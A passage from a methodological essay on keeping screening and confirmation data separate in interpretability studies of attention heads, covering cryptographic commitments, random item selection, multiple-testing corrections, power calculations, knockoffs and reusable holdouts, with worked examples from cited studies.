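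A Merkle tree shortens the commitment when there are many items. The team hashes the salted codes in pairs, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one value, the root, is left, and publishes only that. With 256 items, the tree has eight levels above the codes, so to show that an item belongs to the set, the team reveals the item, its salt and eight other hashes. The verifier combines these and checks that the result equals the root. A tree saves little in a small study, since Karamuk and colleagues needed only about 67 bytes per item without one, or about 21 kilobytes for the 320 items in the running example. Proving that one item is in the set also does not show that another is absent, which separation requires.

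### Letting chance choose what the verifier sees

Some teams cannot publish their items even afterwards, perhaps because the items come from private documents. They can open a sample, but if they choose it themselves, they can leave out cases that would count against them. In the protocol of Karamuk and colleagues, the holder of the items first registers its signed list of codes with several independent servers. A random value from a public network, which emits a new one every three seconds, then determines which items the holder must open. The network emits that value only after the servers have accepted the list, so the holder cannot arrange the list to suit it.

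A random sample finds widespread problems but often misses isolated ones. If each item has a 10% chance of selection, the sample will include at least one of fifty bad items more than 99% of the time, but a single bad item only 10% of the time.

The holder might also register several versions of the list and show only the one with the most favourable sample. With 1,000 items, of which ten are bad, a 10% sample misses all ten about 35% of the time. A holder who can pick the best of five samples avoids detection 88% of the time. This is selection bias again, now in the audit. Karamuk and colleagues prevent it by agreeing on a name for the audit in advance and having the servers accept only one list under that name. They also point out that sampling cannot detect items the holder left off the list.

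### Two parties who cannot share items

Suppose one laboratory screened heads on prompts from its confidential documents, and a second laboratory wants to confirm the result on its own confidential prompts. Neither is allowed to see the other's items, and there may be no third party that both trust. Private set intersection lets them find out which items they have in common, or only how many, without revealing the rest.

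In one simple version, both laboratories convert each item into an element $g$ of a mathematical group in which raising an element to a power is easy but recovering the exponent is infeasible. The first laboratory raises its elements to a secret power $a$ and sends them to the second, which raises them to its own secret power $b$. They do the same with the second laboratory's items in the opposite order. Because

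$$(g^a)^b = (g^b)^a,$$

an item that both hold ends up with the same value in both lists, while the other values reveal nothing useful. If the second laboratory shuffles the first one's values before returning them, the first learns only the number of matches.

A dishonest laboratory could enter all 32,256 possible prompts instead of its real 64 and so learn the other laboratory's list. Both laboratories should therefore agree on the number of items and commit to their inputs beforehand, so that an auditor could check them in a dispute. The method is pointless within a single team because the same people hold both sets.

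### Only exact matches

All of these methods compare codes, so they can show only that no item appears in both sets with the same wording. The team could reword all 64 screening items, put them in the confirmation set, and still publish two lists with no code in common.

Family codes help reveal reworded copies, because a copy should have the same template or source as its original. But the codes depend on the team's own labels, so this check misses a mislabeled copy. Once the team publishes its items, a verifier can search them for near-duplicates. If the items have to stay private, the team can let one outsider read both sets under a confidentiality agreement and report the result.

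### Access logs

An access log is the most direct evidence about earlier use, but it also depends most on the honesty of the people who keep it. Xu and Chen numbered every contact that they or their tools had with held-out material, and tried to log each one beforehand. Entries 39 to 58 and 60 belong to the first of the four studies. They record steps such as building the item files, copying them to a rented computer, counting rows, running the analysis and sending a draft to an AI reviewer. Entry 47 is the mistaken upload of the hash lists, and entry 60 is a review that they forgot to log and added later.

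These two entries make the log more believable, since a log written only to impress readers would probably leave them out. But a reader cannot know whether Xu and Chen forgot any other contacts. A team can rely less on memory by keeping the confirmation items in one place and having the storage system record each time someone opens them, though the system cannot record what people do with a copy.

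*Where Grounding Accuracy Lives on the IoU Curve* (2026), which withdraws an earlier claim of separation, recommends recording who had access to which split and for what purpose, whether the labels were available, and whether the access influenced a decision. The last field matters most for a confirmation. Someone who ran one head on ten items may have learned something about that head, unlike someone who only opened the file to count its rows. The paper also recommends identifying data by content hashes, because a file's content can change while its name stays the same.

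### Drawing the items after the freeze

The team can avoid much of this difficulty by creating the confirmation set only after it has fixed the heads. For example, on Monday it could fix its eight heads, its pass rule and its generator, and announce that a public random value from Tuesday will pick 256 of the 3,968 possible prompts that combine new names with new templates.

Suppose a researcher had secretly run all 3,968 prompts before Monday and used the results to choose the heads. The 256 prompts drawn on Tuesday would still give an unbiased estimate of each head's average over the 3,968, because Tuesday's draw cannot depend on Monday's choice. So for a claim about those 3,968 prompts, it doesn't matter whether anyone used the items earlier.

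It does matter for a claim about templates in general, since there are only four new ones and the team may have had them all along. Suppose again that 5% of the variance in a head's effect lies between templates, and that someone picked the best of 784 null heads by its average over all 3,968 prompts. That average would be about

$$3.17\times\sqrt{\frac{0.05}{4}+\frac{0.95}{3{,}968}}\approx0.36\text{ logits},$$

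and no random draw from those prompts would remove it. The remedy is for someone who doesn't know which heads the team chose to write new templates after the freeze.

The random value used to select the items has to be public, or at least outside the team's control. A team that could try 20 seeds and keep the best result would get a given head with no real effect past a 5% test about 64% of the time. If the items must also stay secret, the team can commit to a secret key in advance and compute the seed from that key and the later public value. The team then cannot choose the items, and nobody else can reproduce them without the key.

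Marincat first fixed the code, the decision rules and a list of every seed for the arithmetic operations that had come up during development, and only then drew the master seed. The software derived the new task from the master seed, skipping the seeds on the list. The completed manifest, which recorded the seeds, test set sizes and expected file hashes, went into the public archive before training began. An exclusion list is useful but not enough by itself, because different seeds can produce the same item when there are few possible items. Nusrat used test seeds outside the range of the public ones and also reports that no test item repeats a public prompt or set of numbers.

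If Nusrat's test items leak, a new key will produce another 1,200 from the same generators, but the item families will stay the same. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) has a stronger form of this limitation. It stores no held-out cases and instead generates them by redrawing the numbers in public cases from a private seed, so each held-out case belongs to the same family as a public one. Redrawing the numbers prevents anyone from memorising the answers, but a confirmation on these cases supports claims only about other numbers in the same kinds of case.

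### Leaving the items with someone else

Another arrangement is to keep the confirmation items from the team entirely. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a model responsible for a task, does this. Users receive a training set for finding components, a validation set for tuning their methods and a public test set, but they cannot see a second, private test set. They upload the components they found, and the organisers run the evaluation. In the task of choosing the right name, the private prompts use names and objects that do not occur in the public training or test sets.

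A small team can ask a colleague at another institution to write the confirmation prompts and keep them private. The team sends its list of eight attention heads and its pass rule, and the colleague runs the ablations and returns the results. The colleague should use their own copy of the software, because code from the team could copy the prompts into its output. Readers have to trust the colleague, who has much less reason than the team to favour the result. This protects only the first use of the prompts, because the team can use the results of each submission to guide the next.

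When items are secret, few people can find mistakes in them. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarks, warns that audits that keep the items private may miss problems with them. Nusrat found two problems in the test's radiation-shielding questions only after running the models, then kept the frozen grading and reported how much difference the problems made.

### What is worth doing in a small study

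Computing the records takes almost no time. Karamuk and colleagues created salted codes for 100,000 items in 0.2 seconds on a laptop. Most of the time goes into writing the scripts, keeping the logs and dealing with mistakes in the records. Marincat's manifest listed 1,224 cases for one test, but the frozen evaluation used 2,448. The software stopped at the mismatch, and Marincat had to document a correction after seeing results. In their fourth study, Xu and Chen did not publish the hashes of the exact prompts before the first call on held-out items, so they reported all of its results as descriptive, although they had no evidence that any prompt had changed.

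For two researchers with 320 templated prompts, the full procedure is probably excessive. They have no reason to keep the prompts secret after the study, so they don't need salts, Merkle trees or private set intersection. At the freeze, they can register one file containing the generator, the screening items, the eight heads, the pass rule and the public random value that will select the confirmation items. Ideally, a colleague writes the new templates afterwards. The researchers publish all the prompts and logs with the paper. This might take an afternoon, and it gives readers better evidence than an elaborate set of hashes for items the team had on its own computers throughout.

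The records also help the team catch its own mistakes. Someone determined to cheat can get around most of the records, but it is much more common for a file to still contain the 64 screening items by accident, and comparing two lists of hashes reveals this immediately.

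## Running the confirmation

After separating its items and dating its plan, the team should decide most of how the confirmation will work before it runs the screen. The number of heads that go forward determines how strict the confirmation must be and how many items it needs.

### How many heads to pass on

Passing more heads lowers the risk that the screen discards one that matters, but each extra head makes the confirmation slightly stricter. Suppose that one of the 784 heads has a true effect of 0.3 logits, the others have none, and their errors are independent. The team has 320 items and accepts a 5% chance of confirming at least one head that has no effect. The last column of the table gives the chance that the head with the real effect passes both the screen and the confirmation.

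| Screening items | Heads passed on | Confirmation items | Ablated runs | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 256 | 52,224 | 52% |
| 64 | 32 | 256 | 58,368 | 72% |
| 64 | 100 | 256 | 75,776 | 84% |
| 160 | 8 | 160 | 126,720 | 84% |

In the first row, as in the earlier comparison with a single strict test, nearly all the losses occur in the screen. Passing 100 heads raises the chance of detection to 84% and takes 45% more runs. Dividing the items evenly works equally well but takes 2.4 times as many runs as the first design, because each extra screening item must be run with all 784 heads. If compute is limited, a short screen with a long list of survivors is the better choice. A longer list also helps when several heads have strong effects, since these could otherwise take most of the eight places.

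### What to freeze

The team has to freeze the controls and the exact intervention, along with the heads, items, measure and pass rule. If the intervention replaces activations with averages, the team also has to fix which items supply those averages. It needs a written rule for exclusions, which may allow it to drop prompts that the intact model gets wrong, but it must not drop prompts based on the results of an ablation.

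A one-sided test for a drop in the logit difference can't confirm a head whose removal raises it. If the team ranked heads by the size of their effect regardless of sign, it should record the sign of each head's effect in the screen and test for an effect in that direction.

### Correcting for several tests

If the team tests eight useless heads at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 34% when the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so a head passes only if its p-value, the chance that a useless head would average at least as much, is at most 0.05/8, or 0.00625. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the total error is at most 5% even if the heads' results are correlated. With 256 independent items, a head has to average at least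 0.156 logits to pass.

Holm's procedure gives the same protection but often passes more heads. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/8, the second with 0.05/7, the third with 0.05/6, and so on. The team stops at the first p-value above its limit, and that head and all later ones fail. The table shows both methods applied to invented results with a standard error of 0.0625 logits.

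| Average effect (logits) | p-value | Limit under Holm | Bonferroni | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | < 0.0001 | 0.0063 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.31 | < 0.0001 | 0.0071 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.24 | < 0.0001 | 0.0083 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.17 | 0.0033 | 0.0100 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.15 | 0.0082 | 0.0125 | Fail | Pass |
| 0.14 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | Fail | Pass |
| 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.0250 | Fail | Fail |
| −0.02 | 0.63 | 0.0500 | Fail | Fail |

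To see why the looser limits are safe, suppose three of the eight heads have no effect. Holm's procedure can pass at most the five real heads before it passes one of these three, so it passes the first of them no later than the sixth step, where the limit is 0.05/3. The chance that any of the three has a p-value that low is at most 5%. Holm is therefore the better choice for deciding which heads pass. Bonferroni is easier to turn into confidence limits, since the team only has to subtract 0.156 logits from each average to get lower limits that all hold together with 95% confidence.

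The correction covers only eight tests, although the team started with 784 heads, because the team chose the eight before it saw any result on the new items. Whichever eight the screen had picked, the chance of confirming a useless one would be at most 5%, so the overall chance is also at most 5%. Correcting for all 784 heads again would roughly double the number of items the team needs.

The team has to count every test that could produce a pass. If it tests eight heads on two measures and accepts a pass on either, it has run 16 tests. If it retests the failed heads on another set of items, those tests count too.

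### How many items the confirmation needs

A head with true effect $\theta$ has to clear the Bonferroni limit, and the team wants this to happen with a certain probability, the power of the test. For $m$ heads, the required number of independent items is

$$n=\left(\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/m}+z_{\text{power}})\,\sigma}{\theta}\right)^2,$$

where $z_p$ is the value below which a standard normal draw falls with probability $p$. For eight heads, an overall error of 5% and 80% power, the two values are 2.498 and 0.842. With $\sigma=1$ and $\theta=0.2$ logits, the team needs 279 items. The 256 items in the running example give 76% power for such a head.

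Now suppose the team takes $\theta$ from the screen, where the head averaged 0.5 logits. The formula gives a sample size of only 45 items. But if the true effect is 0.2 and the rest of the screening average was selection bias, the head has only a 12% chance of passing. If it fails with an average of 0.1 logits, the ordinary 95% interval runs from −0.19 to 0.39, which includes both zero and the true effect. The failure would therefore reflect the size of the study more than the head's effect.

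The small study also exaggerates any effect it confirms. A head needs an average of at least 0.37 logits to pass with 45 items, so a head with a true effect of 0.2 will average about 0.45 when it passes. With 279 items, that average is 0.22. To avoid this bias, the team should report the estimates for all eight heads, including those that fail.

A better starting point for the sample-size calculation is the smallest effect that would matter for the team's claim. The team can estimate the standard deviation from the screening items. If related prompts make some items partly redundant, the team multiplies the number of items by the design effect. For example, a design effect of 1.35 raises 279 items to 377.

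The 80% power applies to each head separately. If all eight heads have effects of 0.2 logits and their results are independent, the chance that all eight pass is 17%, so one or two failures are not surprising in a study with the usual power. The team would need about 490 items to raise the chance that all eight pass to 80%.

### Controls and the pass rule

An average above zero is weak evidence, because removing almost any part of a model disturbs the output slightly. With enough items, the team could confirm heads that have no specific role in choosing a name. It therefore needs to measure the effect of removing a comparable head that the screen did not choose.

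A matched control is a head that was not chosen, usually from the same layer and with outputs of similar size. The team should match on properties it can measure without ablating anything. If it picks the heads with the smallest effects in the screen, the controls will tend to be weaker than ordinary heads, and the chosen heads will look more special than they are.

Running the control on the same items makes the comparison more precise. If a head's effect and its control's effect both have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a correlation of $r$, the standard deviation of their difference is

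$$\sigma_{\text{diff}}=\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}.$$

To detect a difference of 0.2 logits, the team needs 279 items if $r=0.5$ and 558 if $r=0$. Averaging over several matched controls also reduces the noise.

The team can also require an effect above some minimum size. This is more informative than a test against zero, but a head whose effect is only slightly above the minimum is hard to confirm. If the minimum is 0.1 logits and the true effect is 0.2, the test has to detect the difference of 0.1, which takes about 1,116 items.

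### Eight heads in Qwen2.5-7B

Erramilli's experiment on copying in Qwen2.5-7B, in which a second "B" should lead to "blue", combines most of these steps. Erramilli measured how strongly the model favours the right value over the two wrong ones:

$$M=\ell_{\text{right}}-\log\frac{e^{\ell_{\text{wrong 1}}}+e^{\ell_{\text{wrong 2}}}}{2},$$

where $\ell$ is a logit. The effect of an ablation is the resulting drop in $M$. The prompts covered two sequence lengths and two distances between the repeated letters.

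The first version of the experiment required the model to prefer the right value on at least 95% of prompts. It did so on 92.97%, so Erramilli stopped before looking at any attention or ablation results. The second version used new prompts and kept the 95% threshold, but counted a prompt as eligible only if the model preferred the right value with $M$ at or above log 4, which gives that value at least two thirds of the three values' combined probability.

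Before scoring any prompts, Erramilli assigned 3,072 of them to separate banks. One bank supplied the averages for the ablations, and Erramilli used others to rank heads, choose among them and confirm the choice. Of the 3,072 prompts, 2,612 passed the filter and related checks. Erramilli then took 1,536 of these in the order of their hashes, which works like a fixed shuffle and prevents favouring prompts with convenient scores.

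The attention ranking cut the 784 heads to 32. Erramilli then ablated each of the 32 and chose eight by the lower end of the confidence interval for each head's effect, taking at most two from any layer. This criterion penalises heads whose average effects are high but uncertain. The eight came from six layers.

Each chosen head had a control from the same layer and the same group of heads that share keys and values, the vectors that determine what a head reads. Erramilli picked controls whose attention favored the right value only slightly, and matched them to the chosen heads on attention and output size, but not on the effect of removal. The confirmation used 256 further prompts and gave these average drops in $M$.

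| Replacement for the heads' output | Eight chosen heads | Control heads | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over reference prompts | 3.454 | 0.170 | 3.284 (3.053 to 3.520) |
| Zeros | 4.080 | 0.528 | 3.552 (3.306 to 3.801) |

A drop of 3.454 cuts the odds of the right value against the average wrong one by a factor of about 32. The difference from the controls is about 28 standard errors, so sampling error is not a plausible explanation. The choice of intervention also matters, since zeros did three times as much damage to the controls as averages did.

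This is strong evidence about the eight heads as a group. Because Erramilli removed them together, the confirmation needed no correction for eight tests, but it can't show that each head matters. The evidence for single heads comes from the bank Erramilli used to choose them. Because the controls were low-attention heads, the confirmation also doesn't show how the chosen heads would compare with random heads from the same layers.

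The filter limits the result to prompts on which the model already clearly favours the right value. On unfiltered prompts, the right value was the model's most probable next token only 24.45% of the time. Erramilli committed the code and settings to a private repository before seeing any model results, and acknowledges that this records the order of access to the data but is not an independent preregistration.

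### Testing on another data set

Some researchers take their confirmation items from a different source. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between answering a question and giving up points to consult an expert. They then used activation patching to look for the activations through which the stated point deduction influenced that choice.

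To find where to intervene, You and colleagues scanned eight layers at three positions in the prompt, using 128 questions from MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge exam. They then fixed one layer at each of two positions and tested these on 512 science questions from ARC-Challenge. To check the procedure, they replaced an activation with itself. As a second control, they added a random change of the same size as the patch and subtracted its effect from the patch's effect.

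The test covered three models, two positions, three contrasts between prompts and two versions of the task, for a total of 36 comparisons. Each ran in both directions, which gave 72 tests for the Holm correction. To pass, a comparison needed significant effects in both directions, with the same signs as on the MMLU-Redux questions. Only 18 of the 36 passed.

The p-values came from 2,000 random sign flips. If a patch has no effect, a question's result should be as likely to be positive as negative, so the researchers can reverse signs at random and count how often the average is as large as the real one. If the original arrangement counts as one of the possibilities, as is usual, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2,001, or about 0.0005. This is below the first limit under Holm, which is 0.05/72, or about 0.0007. With 1,000 flips, the smallest possible p-value would have been about 0.001,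 so no result could have passed. A team that uses such a test should check, when it writes its plan, that it has enough flips to get below the first limit.

A pass under this design supports a broader claim than a pass on more questions from the same exam. A failure is harder to interpret, because the screen may have exaggerated the effect or the effect may be weaker on science questions. As with new templates, testing new items from the original source can help distinguish these explanations.

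### Repeated splits and cross-fitting

Teams with few items often split the same pool many times. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) studied prompts that redefine a familiar word as its opposite, such as "small means big". Because of the word's familiar meaning, the model favours the newly defined answer less than when the prompt redefines a neutral word. Wang copied activations from the neutral prompt at three positions and compared the recovery with that from the best two-position patch.

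For each of five models, Wang split the items into discovery and held-out sets 200 times, used the discovery items to choose where to patch, and measured recovery on the held-out items. On a scale where 1 means full recovery, patching three positions had an average held-out advantage of 0.11 to 0.39. The advantage was positive in 83 to 100% of splits, but in two models the 95% interval across splits extended below zero, to −0.01 in one and −0.11 in the other. The model with the −0.11 bound had only 14 eligible items, while the others had 32.

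These splits show whether the result depends on one lucky division of the items. They are not 200 independent confirmations, because every split uses the same 14 or 32 items. If the component is the same in every split, its average over many splits is its average over the pool. With 32 independent items and a standard deviation of 1 logit, the standard error of that average is 0.18 logits, whether the team makes 200 splits or 20,000.

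The spread between splits can mislead as well. If each split holds out a share $h$ of the $n$ items, the held-out averages of a fixed component vary between splits with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{1-h}{h}}.$$

The spread across repeated splits equals the true standard error only when the team holds out half the items. Holding out 80% makes the spread half as large as it should be, and holding out 20% makes it twice as large. So a team could narrow its interval by holding out a larger share of the items, without collecting new evidence. Repeated splits also can't correct for an earlier look at the whole pool, just as cross-validation can't correct for having already chosen genes using every sample.

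Cross-fitting makes fuller use of a pool of items. The team divides its 320 items into halves, chooses eight heads on the first half and tests them on the second, then does the reverse. It tests each head on items it did not use to choose that head, so it can correct for 16 tests and keep the overall error rate at 5%. If the team reported only the heads chosen on both halves, the bias would return, because the selection would then depend on both halves.

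In the running example, cross-fitting would detect a head with an effect of 0.3 logits about 86% of the time, compared with 84% for a single even split. But it requires running all 784 heads on all 320 items, and a team that has those results would do better to apply the strict threshold for 784 tests, which would detect the head 94% of the time. Cross-fitting makes more sense when the candidates are probes or directions that researchers fit to the data, since there may be no fixed list of tests to correct for.

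### Knockoffs

If a team screening sparse autoencoder features can accept a few false positives among many discoveries, it can control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the selected features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this with Model-X knockoffs, which pair every feature with an artificial one for comparison.

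Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences from film reviews to look for features related to positive or negative sentiment in Pythia-70M, a small language model. One layer's autoencoder had 32,768 features, and Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activity. This filter did not use the sentiment labels, so it could not favour features that matched them by chance.

The next step was to generate a knockoff for each feature, with the same correlations to the other features but no information about the labels beyond what the real features contain. Enkhbayar then trained one classifier on all 1,024 variables and compared the weight of each feature, $\beta_j$, with the weight of its knockoff, $\tilde\beta_j$:

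$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|.$$

For a feature that adds nothing about the label, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. For a target rate of 10%, the method uses the smallest threshold $t$ at which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le 0.1.$$

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features exceeded it. The formula implies that at most 11 features had values of −0.158 or below.

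The knockoff method limits the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions to 10%, but the share in any single analysis can be higher. Enkhbayar therefore overstates the guarantee in writing that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false. The guarantee also requires knockoffs that match the distribution of the real features. Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-shaped distribution, but one of the top features was active on only 5.2% of the sentences, and a variable that is zero about 95% of the time does not follow a bell curve. The true error rate is therefore uncertain.

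Knockoffs could make a good screen for a large set of features. But like a probe, they show only an association with the label, so they don't replace the confirmation. Enkhbayar reports no results on held-out sentences, and the classifier's 77.4% accuracy was measured on the sentences used to train it.

### Analysing both stages together

Some statisticians consider it wasteful to leave the screening results out of the final test. In *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis*, Skol, Scott and colleagues (2006) showed that for genetic studies, a joint analysis of both stages usually has more power than a test on the second stage alone, even though the joint test needs a stricter threshold to account for the screen.

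In a joint analysis, the team calculates how often a useless head would pass both the screen and the combined test, then sets the threshold so that this happens at most 5% of the time across all 784 heads. In the pooling described earlier, the team added its screening items to the confirmation but kept the ordinary threshold.

The gain from the joint test depends on how the team divides its items. Suppose it uses 160 in each stage and passes heads that exceed a cutoff of 2.33 standard errors, which lets through about eight useless heads. The joint test's threshold is then about 3.76 standard errors of the combined average, compared with 2.50 standard errors for a separate test of eight heads. A head with a true effect of 0.2 logits has about a 37% chance of passing both stages with the joint test and 30% with the separate one. With 64 screening items and 256 confirmation items, the difference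 is less than one percentage point because the screening items add little information.

A joint analysis is therefore better for detecting as many heads as possible, if the screen followed a fixed rule and used the same measure as the confirmation. Erramilli first ranked heads by attention, so a joint analysis would have had no single effect to combine across the stages.

Separate confirmation is better for estimating how large an effect is, because the combined average still contains some of the luck from the first stage. It can also test the heads on a different population of items, such as new templates, whereas pooling would mix the two populations. A team with a well-defined screen can use both methods if it decides in advance to use the joint test to determine which heads pass and only the confirmation items to estimate effect sizes.

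### Which differences are large enough to read

A confirmation often ends with a comparison between two components or circuits. Researchers judge a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that remains when they disable everything outside the circuit. If $m$ is the average logit difference, then

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{nothing})}.$$

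Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, estimated how much this score varies with the choice of test prompts. For a given circuit, they drew two random samples of 200, with replacement, from its 200 test prompts and recorded the difference between the circuit's scores on the two samples. They repeated this 2,000 times and called the 95th percentile of the differences the noise floor. Across 49 combinations of model and task variant, the median noise floor was 5.6 percentage points, with a range from 1.3 to 21.9.

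Two circuits that score 85% and 89% on separate sets of 200 prompts are typically too close to rank. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, a floor of 5.6 points implies a standard error of about 2 points for each score, so a score of 85% is consistent with a true value of roughly 81 to 89%. The floor is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 1,570 prompts in each set. A team that tests both circuits on the same prompts can analyse the difference prompt by prompt and may need far fewer.

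Rai, Geva and Yao used the floors to judge whether a circuit found on one version of a task also works on another. They tested 136 pairs of versions in both directions and counted a failure only when the loss of faithfulness exceeded the larger of the two floors. Of the 272 tests, 100 failed. Chance would produce about seven failures at most, because a difference exceeds the floor in a given direction about 2.5% of the time. The overall pattern is therefore well supported, but some individual results are not. In one of the seven pairs that failed in both directions, one loss was 5.9 points against a floor of 5.3, so a new set of 200 prompts could easily reverse that result.

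The floor can also be so high that no comparison is possible. In one version of a task, the score with everything disabled nearly equaled the full model's, so the denominator was close to zero and the floor reached about 122 points. Rai, Geva and Yao excluded that comparison. A team can find such cases by computing the denominator and the floor on its screening items before the freeze, while it can still choose another measure.

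## Leaks that remain when no item is shared

A confirmation set that shares no item with the screening set can still lose its independence if the team changes the analysis after seeing the results. Suppose the eight heads do worse than the team hoped on the 256 confirmation items. Someone suggests that the prompts were too long, that the logit difference was the wrong measure, or that a few odd prompts lowered the averages. The team makes the change and runs the same 256 items again. The confirmation results have now influenced the analysis they were supposed to test.

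### Choices made after seeing the results

In his project on recognising live music, Meiklejohn lists ways the held-out labels could change the system without being used to train the model. After learning which songs the system confuses, he could add a feature, exclude unusually short tracks, move a confidence threshold, or stop working once the score looks acceptable. In a study of attention heads, held-out results could similarly influence the choice of layer, measure, prompt format and rule for excluding prompts.

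A few options for each choice soon add up. Four prompt formats, five measures and five exclusion rules give 100 variants of the analysis. If a head has no effect under any of them, each variant has the usual standard deviation of 1 logit, and their errors are independent, the best variant shows an average effect of

$$\kappa_{100}\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\approx2.51\times0.0625\approx0.16\text{ logits}.$$

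At least one of the 100 variants would pass an ordinary 5% test over 99% of the time if their errors were independent. Variants of one analysis on the same items normally share most of their error, which lowers both this rate and the bias. When their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the bias is only 0.05 logits, but the best variant still passes about 19% of the time.

The decision to stop testing can leak in the same way. If the team tests a useless head after 64, 128, 192 and 256 items and stops at the first pass, the head passes about 12% of the time instead of 5%. Debugging can also leak, though less obviously. If a team searches its code for errors only after a failure and then reruns the test, a useless head gets a second chance to pass.

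A Bonferroni correction for the number of tests works only if the team could have listed all the tests in advance. Suppose the team measures 100 useless heads one at a time on the confirmation items, then takes the 50 or so with positive averages and ablates them together on the same items. If the heads' errors are independent and their effects add up, the group will show an effect of about 2.5 logits, which is 5.6 standard errors above zero. The Bonferroni threshold for all 101 tests is 3.3 standard errors. The correction fails because the results of the first 100 tests determine which heads are in the last one. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) cites a classic simulation of the same mistake, known as Freedman's paradox, in which a regression on variables chosen from the same data finds relationships that do not exist.

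### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to keep asking questions of one holdout, their term for a set like the confirmation set. The researchers can do whatever they like with their working data, but only a program can read the holdout. Each question has to be an average over items of some value between 0 and 1, such as a probe's accuracy. The program, called Thresholdout, starts with a tolerance $T$, a noise level and a budget $B$, and handles each question as follows:

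1. It computes the average on the working data and the average on the holdout.
2. It adds random noise to $T$ and checks whether the two averages differ by more than this noisy threshold.
3. If they don't, it returns the average from the working data, so the researchers learn only that the two roughly agree.
4. If they do, it returns the holdout average plus fresh noise, subtracts one from the budget, and draws new noise for the threshold.
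5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

(The paper's introduction describes the noisy answer as coming from the training data, but the pseudocode uses the holdout.)

The noise makes the program differentially private, which means that replacing any one holdout item barely changes the probability of any answer. Researchers who know only the answers therefore learn very little about the particular items in the holdout and can't fit their next question to those items.

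Dwork and colleagues prove that, with a large enough holdout, all the answers are probably close to the population values, however the researchers choose their questions. The guarantee lasts until the working data have misled them $B$ times, by more than half the permitted error. For $m$ questions, a permitted error of $\tau$ and a failure probability of $\beta$, their theorem implies that a holdout of this size is enough when the budget is small:

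$$n=\frac{1536\,B\,\ln(4m/\beta)}{\tau^2}.$$

For 100 questions, an error of 0.1, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the formula requires about 1.4 million items. With 256 items, the smallest error bound it gives is 7.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it guarantees nothing.

Logit differences add to the problem because they have no fixed range. If the team cuts them off at −4 and 4 logits and rescales them, an error of 0.1 corresponds to 0.8 logits, which is larger than almost any effect in the running example. The budget would also run out quickly, because the working data and the holdout disagree in cases like that of the useless head that ranked first in the screen with 0.40 logits.

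The alternative to a reusable holdout is to use new items for every question. By a standard bound for averages, 415 items per question give the same accuracy and confidence, so 100 questions need about 41,500 items. By these formulas, the reusable holdout needs fewer items only when there are more than roughly 3,000 questions. In *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) similarly concluded that the proven bounds for this family of methods beat simple splitting only when both the data set and the number of rounds are large.

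The bounds require so many items partly because they must hold even when someone deliberately tries to overfit. When Rogers and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 5,000 items with the most damaging questions they could devise, the actual error was far below the best bound they could prove. Thresholdout may therefore work with many fewer items than the formula requires, though without a guarantee. Their own method, Guess and Check, lets researchers guess an estimate and its margin of error by any means, then checks the guess on a holdout. Each failed check widens the later intervals. In their tests, it did better than splitting the data even at modest sample sizes.

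### Limiting what the team learns

Another result in the paper by Dwork and colleagues is more useful for a few hundred items. Suppose the team has received only $k$ pass-or-fail answers from the confirmation set. There are at most $2^k$ possible sequences of answers, so the team might choose among at most $2^k$ tests to run next. Dividing the permitted error by $2^k$ for each test keeps the total across all of them within the permitted error. The table applies this to a final test on the 256 items.

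| Pass-or-fail answers seen earlier | Possible final tests | Threshold (logits) | Chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.16 | 99% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.24 | 82% |
| 20 | about 1 million | 0.33 | 30% |

So a few yes-or-no answers do little harm, as long as the team sees nothing else. A plot of the effects by template would reveal much more than one bit. The earlier team that kept the 50 heads with positive averages used 100 bits, one for the sign of each head's average.

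### Correcting the winner after the search

A more recent method, SIREN, deals with searches for better prompts. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) freeze a shortlist of candidates once the search has ended and evaluate it on items that the search did not use. They split these items in half ten times, each time using one half to set the candidates' weights and the other to measure the weighted average score. A bootstrap over items then gives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the scores and the weights.

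Unlike the reusable holdout, SIREN does not allow researchers to continue the search after they have seen the results. If they use its report to write new prompts, they need new items. Its advantage is that it works with ordinary sample sizes, although its guarantee is approximate and assumes a large number of items.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, with 11 language models and four search budgets. After a random search, the best candidate's score on the full evaluation pool averaged 3.06 percentage points above their reference value. SIREN's estimate was 0.01 points below that value.

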